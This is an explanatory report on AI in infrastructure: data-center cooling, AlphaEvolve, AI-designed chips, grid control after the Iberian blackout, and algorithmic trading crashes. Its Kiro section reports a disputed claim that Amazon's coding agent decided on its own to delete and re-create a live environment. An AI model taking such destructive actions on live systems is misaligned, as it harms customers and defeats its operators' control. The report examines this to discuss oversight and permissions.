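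This is better evidence than Google's comparison with its own past, though it covers only two sites. The equipment and the controllers being replaced were different from Google's, so the smaller savings don't show that Google's figures were wrong.

At each step, the AI considered 100,000 possible actions. It combined each one with 50 measurements from the plant and predicted energy use along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits, such as temperatures. Several neural networks made each prediction, and the system used the spread between their answers as a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit, it kept an action only if

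predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 10 degrees, and the networks predict 9.6 with an uncertainty of 0.3. With α at 1, the sum is 9.9 and the action passes. With α at 2, the sum is 10.2 and the system rejects it.

Luo and colleagues could guarantee that every setting stayed within its permitted range, because the controller chose the settings, but not future temperatures, which depended on whether the predictions were right. They sometimes had to make adjustments by hand, and they allowed small violations. A safety envelope is therefore easier to enforce on a controller's commands than on their effects on the building.

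The system retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far, including the results of its own choices. It also occasionally tried an uncertain action to learn from the outcome. It was therefore a self-changing controller, but people had designed the learning method, and the system did not alter it. Cooling a building more cheaply did not make the controller better at learning, so there was no recursive self-improvement.

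It is less certain how closely this describes Google's own data centers. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one Google used. Without a public primary source, however, the economics survey does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions.

### AlphaEvolve's rules for Google's computers

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs rather than adjusting temperatures and pump speeds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose a change, drawing on earlier programs and a pool of prompts. It then compiles the new program, runs the evaluator, and saves the program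 for further use only if it is correct and ranks near the top.

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve can explore several lines of descent at once. It can evolve separate populations or save the best program of each kind, such as the best short and best long programs. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it rewrites programs that people need for other purposes rather than its own code.

One of those programs helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job, so any processor time it has left is wasted. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a simple function that scores how well each machine suits a job. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that this function recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

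Google's engineers chose this function over a neural network trained for the same task because it performed better and because they could read it, predict its behaviour and debug it. If the function puts a job on the wrong machine, an engineer can redo the calculation to find out why. With a neural network, the explanation may be spread over thousands of learned parameters, and fixing the error may require retraining.

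Their choice also makes oversight easier. Borg can apply the rule far faster than anyone could review each placement, but the rule doesn't change between placements. AI can invent a rule for critical infrastructure without changing it once it is in use, which gives engineers time to examine the rule before installing it.

### What small gains add up to

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip. This one multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The matrices are too big to process in one piece, so the kernel divides them into tiles, and the size of the tiles affects its speed. AlphaEvolve had no information about the hardware and learned only from measured run times. It found tile sizes that made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the versions human experts had designed.

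Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The kernel runs 1.23 times as fast as before, so it takes about 19 percent less time. For that to save 1 percent overall, the kernel must have taken up only about 5 percent of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have cut training time by only about 5 percent.

AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini models, so this gain does feed back into the system that produced it. The feedback is weak, however. A 90-day training run would finish about 22 hours earlier. Ten successive cuts of 1 percent would leave

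0.99^10 ≈ 0.904

of the original time, a reduction of about 9.6 percent. It would take 69 such cuts to halve the time. Ten successive gains of 0.7 percent in computing capacity would add up to about 7 percent.

Ten equal gains would be steady progress rather than an explosion. If the first cut were 1 percent and each later one were 20 percent larger than the last, ten cuts would reduce training time by about 23 percent, and the gains would still be growing. We can't tell from one kernel improvement which pattern will follow. Little more time can be saved in the same kernel, so AlphaEvolve would have to find the next gains elsewhere in the training process.

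Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve on other parts of the computing system and on unrelated problems. *Magellan* (2026) applies it to the rules compilers use to translate programs into efficient machine code. The encryption paper uses it to improve code that runs on Google's AI chips and computes on encrypted data. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it mostly evolves programs that search for mathematical constructions, rather than the constructions themselves.

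*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve took over much of the search for probe designs, while people still had to decide what to search for and notice when the score was misleading. Probes are small detectors that read a language model's internal activity, and AlphaEvolve generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs for them. Researchers first built the test environment and did a small run. They compared its results with measures that AlphaEvolve had not optimised, worked out why those measures lagged behind, and then started a larger run, which could expose new computing bottlenecks. They recommend the method for problems that people can reduce to one number or a set of numbers.

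### Chips that AI helped design

AlphaEvolve also removed redundant logic from arithmetic circuits in Google's AI chips, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. OpenAI has published more detailed results from its first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom. Jalapeño is for inference, or running trained models.

In a post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had rewritten parts of the chip. According to *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the models changed adders, multipliers and other arithmetic circuits. One new multiplier used about 15 percent less logic area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the changes together reduced logic area by about 13 percent in the unit that processes vectors and 10 percent in the unit that multiplies matrices.

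Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these savings apply to individual blocks of logic, not to the whole chip. A 10 percent saving in a unit that fills a third of the chip would free about 3 percent of the total area. In OpenAI's own tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as competing systems, but most of that advantage probably has other causes, such as the company's decision to design the chip, memory and network together for running language models.

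OpenAI used the same approach on an upcoming flagship graphics processor from AMD. It reports improvements of up to 14 percent in a combined measure of power, performance and area, and says its models made about a year's design progress in less than five months. Hardwareluxx notes that this doesn't mean the processor will be 14 percent faster. AMD has already included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture.

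### How engineers check a rewritten circuit

The models rewrote the code that describes each circuit while trying to preserve its function, since a smaller circuit is useless if it produces wrong outputs. Chip-design software from Synopsys then checked whether the new version was functionally correct, how much area it used and whether its signals would arrive on time.

Testing a circuit on every input is often impossible. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and checking them all at a billion pairs per second would take almost 600 years. Chip designers can instead use formal equivalence checking, in which software proves mathematically that two circuits give the same output for every input. Proof is practical for some chip design work, though not for most changes to an AI agent. The proof shows only that the new circuit does the same job as the old one,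 so designers must measure separately whether it is smaller or faster.

OpenAI relied on a weaker check when it tested its models on two small open-source processors. A design scored zero if it failed a simulation or took up more than 16 times the original area. The tests included 9,881 scored runs across both processors and several computing budgets. On one processor, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as the earlier GPT-6 Astra when both improved an existing design on a similar budget.

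All five models scored higher when designing a processor from a written specification than when improving an existing one. OpenAI cautions that the new designs may have omitted features such as performance counters, which do little to raise the score. A designer who relied on the score alone could mistake a processor with missing features for a better one. Checking that the new design is equivalent to the original would prevent this mistake.

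### How long a better circuit takes to reach a data center

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI helped the team get from an initial design to tape-out in nine months. Tape-out is when designers send the finished design to the factory. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that this used to typically take roughly 18 months to two years. He also stressed that skilled engineers guided the models. OpenAI had no second team designing the same chip without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the time saved came from AI and how much from the team's skill.

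The rest of the process took longer, as these dates show:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Work on Jalapeño begins |
| Early 2025 | Engineers start using AI models in the design |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | First chips come back from the factory |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Expected wider deployment |

*OpenAI's Jalapeño*, by Peddie, gives the dates for the start of work and tape-out. Ho appears to place the start of some of the work in November 2025, but Peddie's tape-out date fits better with Infobae's report that the first chips arrived in May (*OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño*, 2026). The forecast for wider deployment comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*.

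Design took nine months, and deployment is planned to start about 13 months after tape-out, for a total of about 22 months. Even if AI could finish the design instantly, the remaining 13 months would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.7 times. When the chip reaches wide use in 2027, about two years will have passed since engineers first used AI models in its design.

Software for a finished chip can improve much faster. Infobae reports that in one test, OpenAI's models raised a program's performance from 0.31 to 88.94 percent of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. The starting point was extremely low, so the increase is little evidence of how the models compare with experts. In a better comparison, OpenAI reports that AI-written code for selected parts of a language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing code by human experts, though the whole model did not speed up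 by that much.

Hardware improvements add to a self-improvement loop much more slowly than software improvements do. AI speeds up only the design and programming work for new chips. A factory still has to make each chip, and engineers must test it before they can depend on it.

### The Amazon Kiro incident

An agent with access to a running cloud service can affect customers immediately, whereas chip designers can check a change for months before it affects a customer. In mid-December 2025, an interruption to Cost Explorer lasted about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Kiro* entry. Customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use the tool to track their spending.

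The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the incident, attributed the AWS outage to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the newspaper's claim that Kiro decided on its own to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access rights. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

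Amazon also disputed the importance of the event. It said that only one service in one of its 39 regions had failed, that computing, storage and databases had continued to work, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the newspaper's report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

The two explanations of the December event are compatible, because what an agent does depends on both its access rights and its choices. An engineer with the same rights could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but rights that are safe for an engineer who would hesitate before deleting a live system may be too broad for an agent that tries deletion as an ordinary repair. Amazon's statement does not describe what Kiro did, so readers cannot tell from it whether the agent chose badly.

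According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon replied that its Kiro tool normally asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer involved in the December incident had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

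That remedy adds a check by another person before an agent or an engineer can change a live service. Google's cooling system relies on a local controller to reject unsafe instructions, which works because engineers can specify acceptable ranges for temperatures and pump speeds. Acceptable changes to a cloud service are harder to specify, since deleting an environment may be routine on a test system and disastrous on a live one. Automatic limits can still help, for example by blocking deletions on live systems unless someone approves them. Neither account suggests that Kiro had changed its own code or parameters, so an agent that never improves itself can pose the same problem.

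## The Iberian blackout and AI in power grid control

Google's cooling system adjusted its settings every five minutes, which was long enough for a person to review each change. A power grid can collapse faster than that. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal went from seemingly normal operation to a total blackout in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. The equipment that acted in those seconds was fixed automation, which follows settings that engineers chose in advance. Investigators did not find AI among the causes. The blackout still helps in judging proposals to put AI in charge of grids, because it shows where people were too slow and what a faster controller would have needed to do better.

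### How a grid stays stable

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generation must match demand at every moment. In Europe, the current alternates at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand.

The first defence is physical. Conventional power stations have heavy turbines and generators that spin in step with the grid. When a power station fails, the others slow down slightly, and the energy stored in their rotation covers the shortfall. This effect is called inertia. The frequency initially falls at a rate of

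Hz per second = 50 × missing power ÷ (2 × stored energy)

If a grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1 gigawatt (GW) of generation, its frequency starts to fall by 0.25 Hz per second. With half the stored energy, it falls twice as fast. Different generators run at different times, so inertia changes with the hour and the season, as ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) shows for Texas. Solar panels and batteries have no rotating mass to contribute, and they connect through inverters, electronic devices that convert direct current to alternating current.

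Slower layers of control then take over:

| Time scale | What acts | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Rotating mass | Physics |
| Under a second | Protective relays disconnect equipment in danger | Fixed settings |
| Seconds | Generators and batteries adjust their output to the frequency | Fixed local rules |
| Seconds to minutes | A control center automatically sends generators new power levels | A central algorithm |
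| Minutes and longer | Power stations start up, lines open or close, markets set new schedules | Operators and market software |

Each layer gives the next one time to act. Operators can therefore run a system where faults develop in milliseconds, as long as the faster layers keep those faults from spreading.

Voltage needs separate controls. It depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without delivering net energy. Producing reactive power raises nearby voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Frequency is nearly the same across a grid, but voltage is local, so a power station in northern Spain can do little about high voltage in the south.

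A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that the amount it produces depends on the square of the voltage, while the amount it absorbs depends on the square of the current. Suppose a busy line produces 60 units and absorbs 100. If the current falls by 30 percent, the line absorbs only 49 units, so it adds 11 units to the grid instead of removing 40. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

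Conventional power stations can counter rising voltage smoothly and automatically. Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, are either on or off, and Spain's operators switched them by hand. Some transformers adjust voltage automatically, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). When voltage rose quickly, Spain therefore relied mostly on automatic regulators at a few power stations and on operators in the control room.

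### The half hour before the collapse

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published the official investigation in March 2026. The panel that wrote it had 49 experts from grid operators and regulators and was led by two people from countries the blackout did not affect.

Around noon on 28 April, wind and solar accounted for about 70 percent of Spain's generation. Ten conventional plants, fewer than usual, were providing continuous voltage control, and most of them were in the center and north of the country.

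For about five minutes from 12:03, power and voltage swung back and forth 0.63 times a second. The panel traced the swings to inverters in one area of southern Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Bialek blames faulty controls at a single solar plant. A slower oscillation began at 12:19 and lasted three minutes. In this one, the Iberian grid swung against the grids of eastern Europe, a pattern engineers already knew well.

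Operators in Spain and France followed their agreed procedure by cutting Spain's exports to France and reconnecting power lines inside Spain, and the oscillations died down. But both measures reduced the current on Spanish lines, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some of the reactors that hold voltage down, because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, counted 17 reactors disconnected and five lines reconnected within ten minutes.

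By 12:32 the voltage on the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network had settled below 420 kV and the grid looked stable. Operators had reconnected some reactors, but only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides on the findings. The operators had dealt with the oscillations, but in doing so they had given up some of their protection against high voltage.

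### The last 90 seconds

At 12:32:00 the voltage began to rise again. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and their fixed power factor made the rise worse. A plant with a fixed power factor keeps its reactive power in a constant ratio to its output. If it absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW, it absorbs only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high.

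Smaller wind and solar plants cut or lost another 208 MW. Demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems had switched themselves off and the homes beneath them were drawing power from the grid. Large blocks of generation then disconnected:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
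| 12:33:17–18 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects, and the grid collapses |

Each time generation was lost, the grid also lost equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, and the current on the lines fell. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect. The two losses near Badajoz came less than half a second apart, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

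The automatic emergency plan then made things worse. When frequency falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers to bring demand back into line with supply. The relays worked as designed, but those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage further. This remedy suits a simple shortage of generation, but in Spain high voltage had caused the shortage, and the relays did not take voltage into account.

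The collapse was also too brief to count as a voltage incident under Europe's classification rules, which require a deviation lasting more than 30 seconds. A section of the final report, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), states that the voltage was more than 10 percent above its reference value for 16 seconds.

### What the panel found

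The panel found no single cause. Its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power control could have prevented the cascade. Spain had equipment to provide some of this control but could not use it in time, because operators had to decide on each reactor and switch it manually. They also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026).

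Power stations also contributed. Several large conventional stations met their reactive power targets less than 75 percent of the time, and the rules set no financial penalty for missing them. Many wind and solar plants disconnected too early because their protection settings were stricter than the rules allowed or cut them off without a delay. Spain also let its 400-kV network reach 435 kV, the highest voltage at which some generators were required to stay connected, so there could be no safety margin.

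The blackout was a voltage problem, and more inertia would not have absorbed the excess reactive power. Many people initially blamed a lack of inertia, but the panel rejected this explanation. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronized with Europe's.

Some of the sequence remains uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes passages explaining that the owners of several plants had no fault records to show why the plants had disconnected, and that clocks at different sites did not agree closely enough to put every event in order. Engineers would need such records to train an AI controller or build a realistic simulation for it.

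The panel's 22 recommendations include automatic switching of reactors, wind and solar plants that respond to voltage, checks on protection settings, and emergency plans that can handle rapid voltage changes. The panel also wants Spain to keep its main network between 380 and 420 kV, as other European countries do. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says the technology for these solutions can already be deployed. Grid operators can therefore fix the weaknesses that caused this blackout without waiting for learning controllers.

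The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and the companies still disagree about it. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, says it did not fail, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the association of large electricity companies blames Red Eléctrica for running too few conventional generators and ignoring earlier warnings.

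### When people could still have helped

The Iberian grid began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid 22 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected. Nobody could have diagnosed a new kind of failure and found the right remedy in that time. In the 57 seconds before the transformer disconnected, an operator might have connected a reactor or two, but automatic switching would have had a far better chance.

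Operators had much more time to act earlier in the day. That morning, voltage changed by about 45 kV in five minutes and some large electricity users disconnected. EPRI asks why operators did not then start hydroelectric plants, which can start quickly, control voltage and damp oscillations. Spain has about 20 GW of hydroelectric capacity, and many of the plants had run earlier that day. Operators had nearly an hour and a half, from 11:06 to 12:32, to bring some of them back.

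Staff could have acted the night before the blackout, when one of two generators assigned to control voltage in the southwest became unavailable, but Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement. A warning had also come six days before the blackout, when voltage there rose by around 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV in places.

EPRI's questions deserve some caution because Iberdrola and Endesa, two electricity companies with an interest in who is blamed, paid for its review, though the timeline does not depend on who paid. EPRI also used the panel's earlier factual report from October 2025, and it does not know whether operators tried to start the hydroelectric plants.

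Recordings supplied by Endesa suggest that speed was not the only obstacle. Red Eléctrica's operators discussed the shortage of voltage control in the south, but mentioned the market's merit order, which puts the cheapest power stations first, as a limit on bringing in more generators. The recordings do not show whether the operators believed they could override the merit order. A faster controller would have faced the same limit if it had to follow the merit order too.

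People were also essential to restoring power, which took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Several attempts to restart regional grids from their own power stations failed. In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator warned that the full restoration process had never been tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

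### The case for AI in the control room

The case for AI starts with the speed of modern grids. Inverters respond in fractions of a second, and their behaviour depends on software that can interact in ways engineers don't yet understand well. Bialek describes this as a move from physics-based to software-based operation. EPRI warns that grids are becoming more brittle and may fail without the early signs that experienced operators learned to recognise. If people can't respond in the last minute before a failure, automatic equipment has to, sometimes in conditions its designers did not expect.

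Operators must also coordinate far more devices. If 30 lines and reactors can each be on or off, there are 2^30 combinations, or about a billion. A large grid also has thousands of solar plants and batteries and perhaps millions of rooftop systems. An operator can't compare all the combinations, but a trained AI controller might find a good one in under a second.

Operators had too much to do on the day of the blackout. They made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning, and one reactor in the south changed state six times in three hours. Control rooms use simulations to look for hidden dangers, but these typically run only every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, so the latest results are out of date after a burst of switching. Many alarms at once can make this worse by hiding the important one among those that need no action.

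The strongest argument for controllers that learn is that fixed automation can make a failure worse. Spain's emergency relays disconnected customers to correct the frequency, even though this raised the voltage. A controller that accounted for both could have looked for a better response, such as having batteries supply power while their inverters absorbed reactive power, which would have helped raise the frequency and hold down the voltage without disconnecting anyone. The recommended changes to the emergency plans will help with such failures, but engineers can write fixed rules only for failures they have thought of.

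### What a faster controller would still have lacked

A learning controller in Red Eléctrica's control room would have had few ways to act. Operators had to switch the shunt reactors manually, and Spanish rules kept wind and solar plants at a fixed power factor. The controller would also have had incomplete data, because neither the national operator nor local network companies could monitor most rooftop solar systems. Spain would first have needed better sensors and remotely controlled equipment, and simple automatic rules might then have been enough without a learning controller.

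Simple rules that act at machine speed but don't learn have worked elsewhere. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, and 35 reactive power devices switched automatically in quick succession. EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse. France's grid operator, RTE, has automated about half of its comparable equipment.

A bigger difficulty is that a controller would have to learn about rare disasters in a simulation, and the simulation may be wrong. Before a 2023 blackout in Brazil that cut power to about 30 million people, the grid operator's models misrepresented how inverters would behave, so its staff didn't know they were running the grid at risk. An AI trained on those models would have learned the same mistake.

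Greater speed can also cause trouble. EPRI notes that operators normally pause between switching actions because transformers and customers' equipment take time to react. A controller that acted every second could switch several more devices before the first had taken full effect. Wiener's warning about controllers on very different time scales applies here even if no person is involved.

### What researchers have tested

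RTE has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which AI agents manage simulated grids. The agents keep power lines from overloading by changing how the lines connect at substations and, in some versions, by adjusting generators. Yoon and colleagues won the 2020 contest and described their agent in *Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (2021). The agent used reinforcement learning and avoided a blackout in every test scenario.

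This shows that an agent can learn to coordinate many switches over several days of simulated operation. It is weak evidence about events like the Iberian blackout, because the simulation advances in five-minute steps and the entire collapse would fit within one step.

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao and colleagues, 2020) describes a voltage-control agent that came closer to real operation, with a prototype in the control center of the electricity company in China's Jiangsu province. The prototype received data on the real grid every five minutes and worked out in less than a second how to correct voltages and reduce losses. The evaluation used snapshots of the real grid, so it tested the quality of the agent's answers, but not what would happen if the agent ran the grid unsupervised through an emergency.

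Language-model agents set up and run the simulations that engineers use to study a grid. Jia, Cui and Hug tested such a system in *Enhancing LLMs for Power System Simulations* (2024). The agents looked up instructions for the simulation software, wrote code, ran it and used the error messages to correct it. They completed 93 percent of tasks in one software package and 97 percent in another. General-purpose models of the time, without this support, completed less than 30 percent of the complex tasks.

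Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. A 7 percent failure rate can be acceptable for a simulation, since an engineer can check the result and run it again, but it would be far too high for commands to a live grid.

### What grid operators use

When AI only plans or advises, people stay in the loop, because a forecast or a suggested switching plan changes nothing until someone acts on it. When AI controls equipment directly, people are at best on the loop, meaning they can monitor and intervene but don't approve each action. Writers who report that "AI runs the grid" often don't say which of these they mean.

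The control room tools in EPRI's 2026 review are mostly conventional software. They simulate what would happen if a line or power station failed, assess whether the grid would remain stable, and alert operators to oscillations. Equipment that acts directly on the grid generally follows rules written by engineers. Some of this equipment uses precisely timed measurements from a wide area to control power stations and batteries.

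The newer AI tools that grid operators have announced mostly do office work and planning. In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator would test a generative AI tool for analysing reports on equipment outages. The same year, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, announced work with Google on software to speed up connections for new power plants. Errors in these jobs can matter, for example if a summary omits an outage that affects the next day's plan, but staff have time to find them.

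### Guaranteed limits

Many engineers accept that learned controllers could be useful, but only within limits that hold even when the controller is wrong. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that the more freedom an AI system has, the more formal structure it needs. Prompt instructions are not enough, and neither are training penalties, since the system can still break a rule it has learned to prefer. They want hard constraints, worst-case tests, continuous monitoring and a fallback. Their paper is a design argument and does not test a controller on a real grid.

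A grid needs a more complicated safety envelope than a cooling plant does. The overvoltage relays in Spain were safety envelopes that each protected its own equipment by disconnecting it, but the combined disconnections brought down the grid. Engineers have to test such limits together, because limits that are safe for each device can be unsafe for the system.

Even a sensible limit on the controller involves a trade-off. A separate program that let an AI switch no more than two reactors a minute would prevent the hasty switching that worries EPRI, but it would also have blocked the rapid response that helped in Sweden. Engineers could allow faster switching when voltage passes a fixed threshold, and return control to simple local rules if the AI fails. They would then have to ensure that the local rules still work after months of AI control, and that operators have kept the skills to take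 over.

### Fixed, trained and retraining controllers

Engineers can rely less on a test if the controller changes afterwards. A relay with fixed settings might disconnect a plant if the voltage stays above 440 kV for one second. Engineers can read that rule, predict what the relay will do and test it against a recording of a past fault. It is harder to predict what happens when many relays act together.

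A trained controller with frozen parameters is harder to understand, but it does not change after training. Engineers can test it in a million simulated emergencies, and the results will still describe the controller in service a year later. Those results may become less relevant as the grid changes, since new solar plants or data centers can create conditions the tests did not cover.

A controller that retrains itself can adapt to those new conditions, but each update may also change how it handles old ones. The Jiangsu prototype combined training in advance with periodic training on new data, much as the cooling controller in Luo and colleagues' experiment retrained every day. Neither is recursive self-improvement, but change-control rules still matter because engineers would have to repeat their tests after each update or rely on limits that hold for every version.

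The Iberian investigation suggests how hard that could be. Grid operators had not ensured that protection settings at many plants met the requirements, even though those settings do not change by themselves. The panel's recommendations include checking them. If these plants had controllers that retrained overnight, an inspection could be out of date the next morning.

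## Automated trading, the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Financial markets moved to machine speed years ago, and regulators added some of the safeguards only after a crash, so the markets provide a record of oversight before and after those safeguards. The two best-documented failures, in 2010 and 2012, involved fast automation, not self-improvement. The programs at the center of both followed rules that people had written.

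### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

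The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders were already nervous about the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

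The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

Trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If other traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, the program would sell 2,700, even though no one new wanted to hold any.

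Some of the first buyers on the afternoon of the 2010 flash crash were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in huge quantities but hold little for long. They accumulated about 3,300 futures contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. With few other buyers, they began trading with one another. In about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds, and standing offers to buy dropped below 1 percent of their morning level.

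At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold roughly 40,000 afterwards, in about half the time and while prices were rising. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the collapse by itself, and the shortage of buyers also mattered.

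The pause covered only the futures, but some individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after a large price move so that staff could check for bad data or excessive losses. Each firm had good reason to stop, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. The overvoltage relays in Spain caused the same kind of problem when each one protected its own equipment. Some firms went back to manual trading, but their staff could follow only a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

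Orders to sell at any price then reached stub quotes, placeholder prices that trading firms post far from the market price to meet a duty to quote at all times. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 p.m. price.

### What high-frequency traders did and did not cause

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every regular E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, using records that identified each account. It compared second-by-second changes in traders' holdings with changes in price. High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and this relationship did not change during the crash. Slower market makers, firms that make money as intermediaries between buyers and sellers, usually did the opposite, but their pattern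 changed during the crash.

This is good evidence against the idea that high-frequency programs suddenly malfunctioned or switched to a new strategy. They could still have done harm, because a strategy that does little damage on a calm day can worsen a fall in prices when other buyers have left. The high-frequency traders and market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. In a summary for LSE, the researchers say that high-frequency traders are not simply electronic versions of traditional market makers, since they buy just before prices rise and sell just before prices fall.

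The fund company's role is also in dispute. Nanex, a market data firm, argues that the company never sent orders that would execute immediately at whatever price buyers were offering. If so, its program waited for buyers and did not keep lowering its price to find them. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the company's orders were meant to execute immediately. The official report drew partly on an early version of the analysis by Kirilenko and colleagues, so their paper is not a fully independent check on it.

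### Knight Capital's incomplete update

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update led it to buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

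The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted how many shares the router had already traded. Power Peg needed that count to know when to stop, but nobody retested it.
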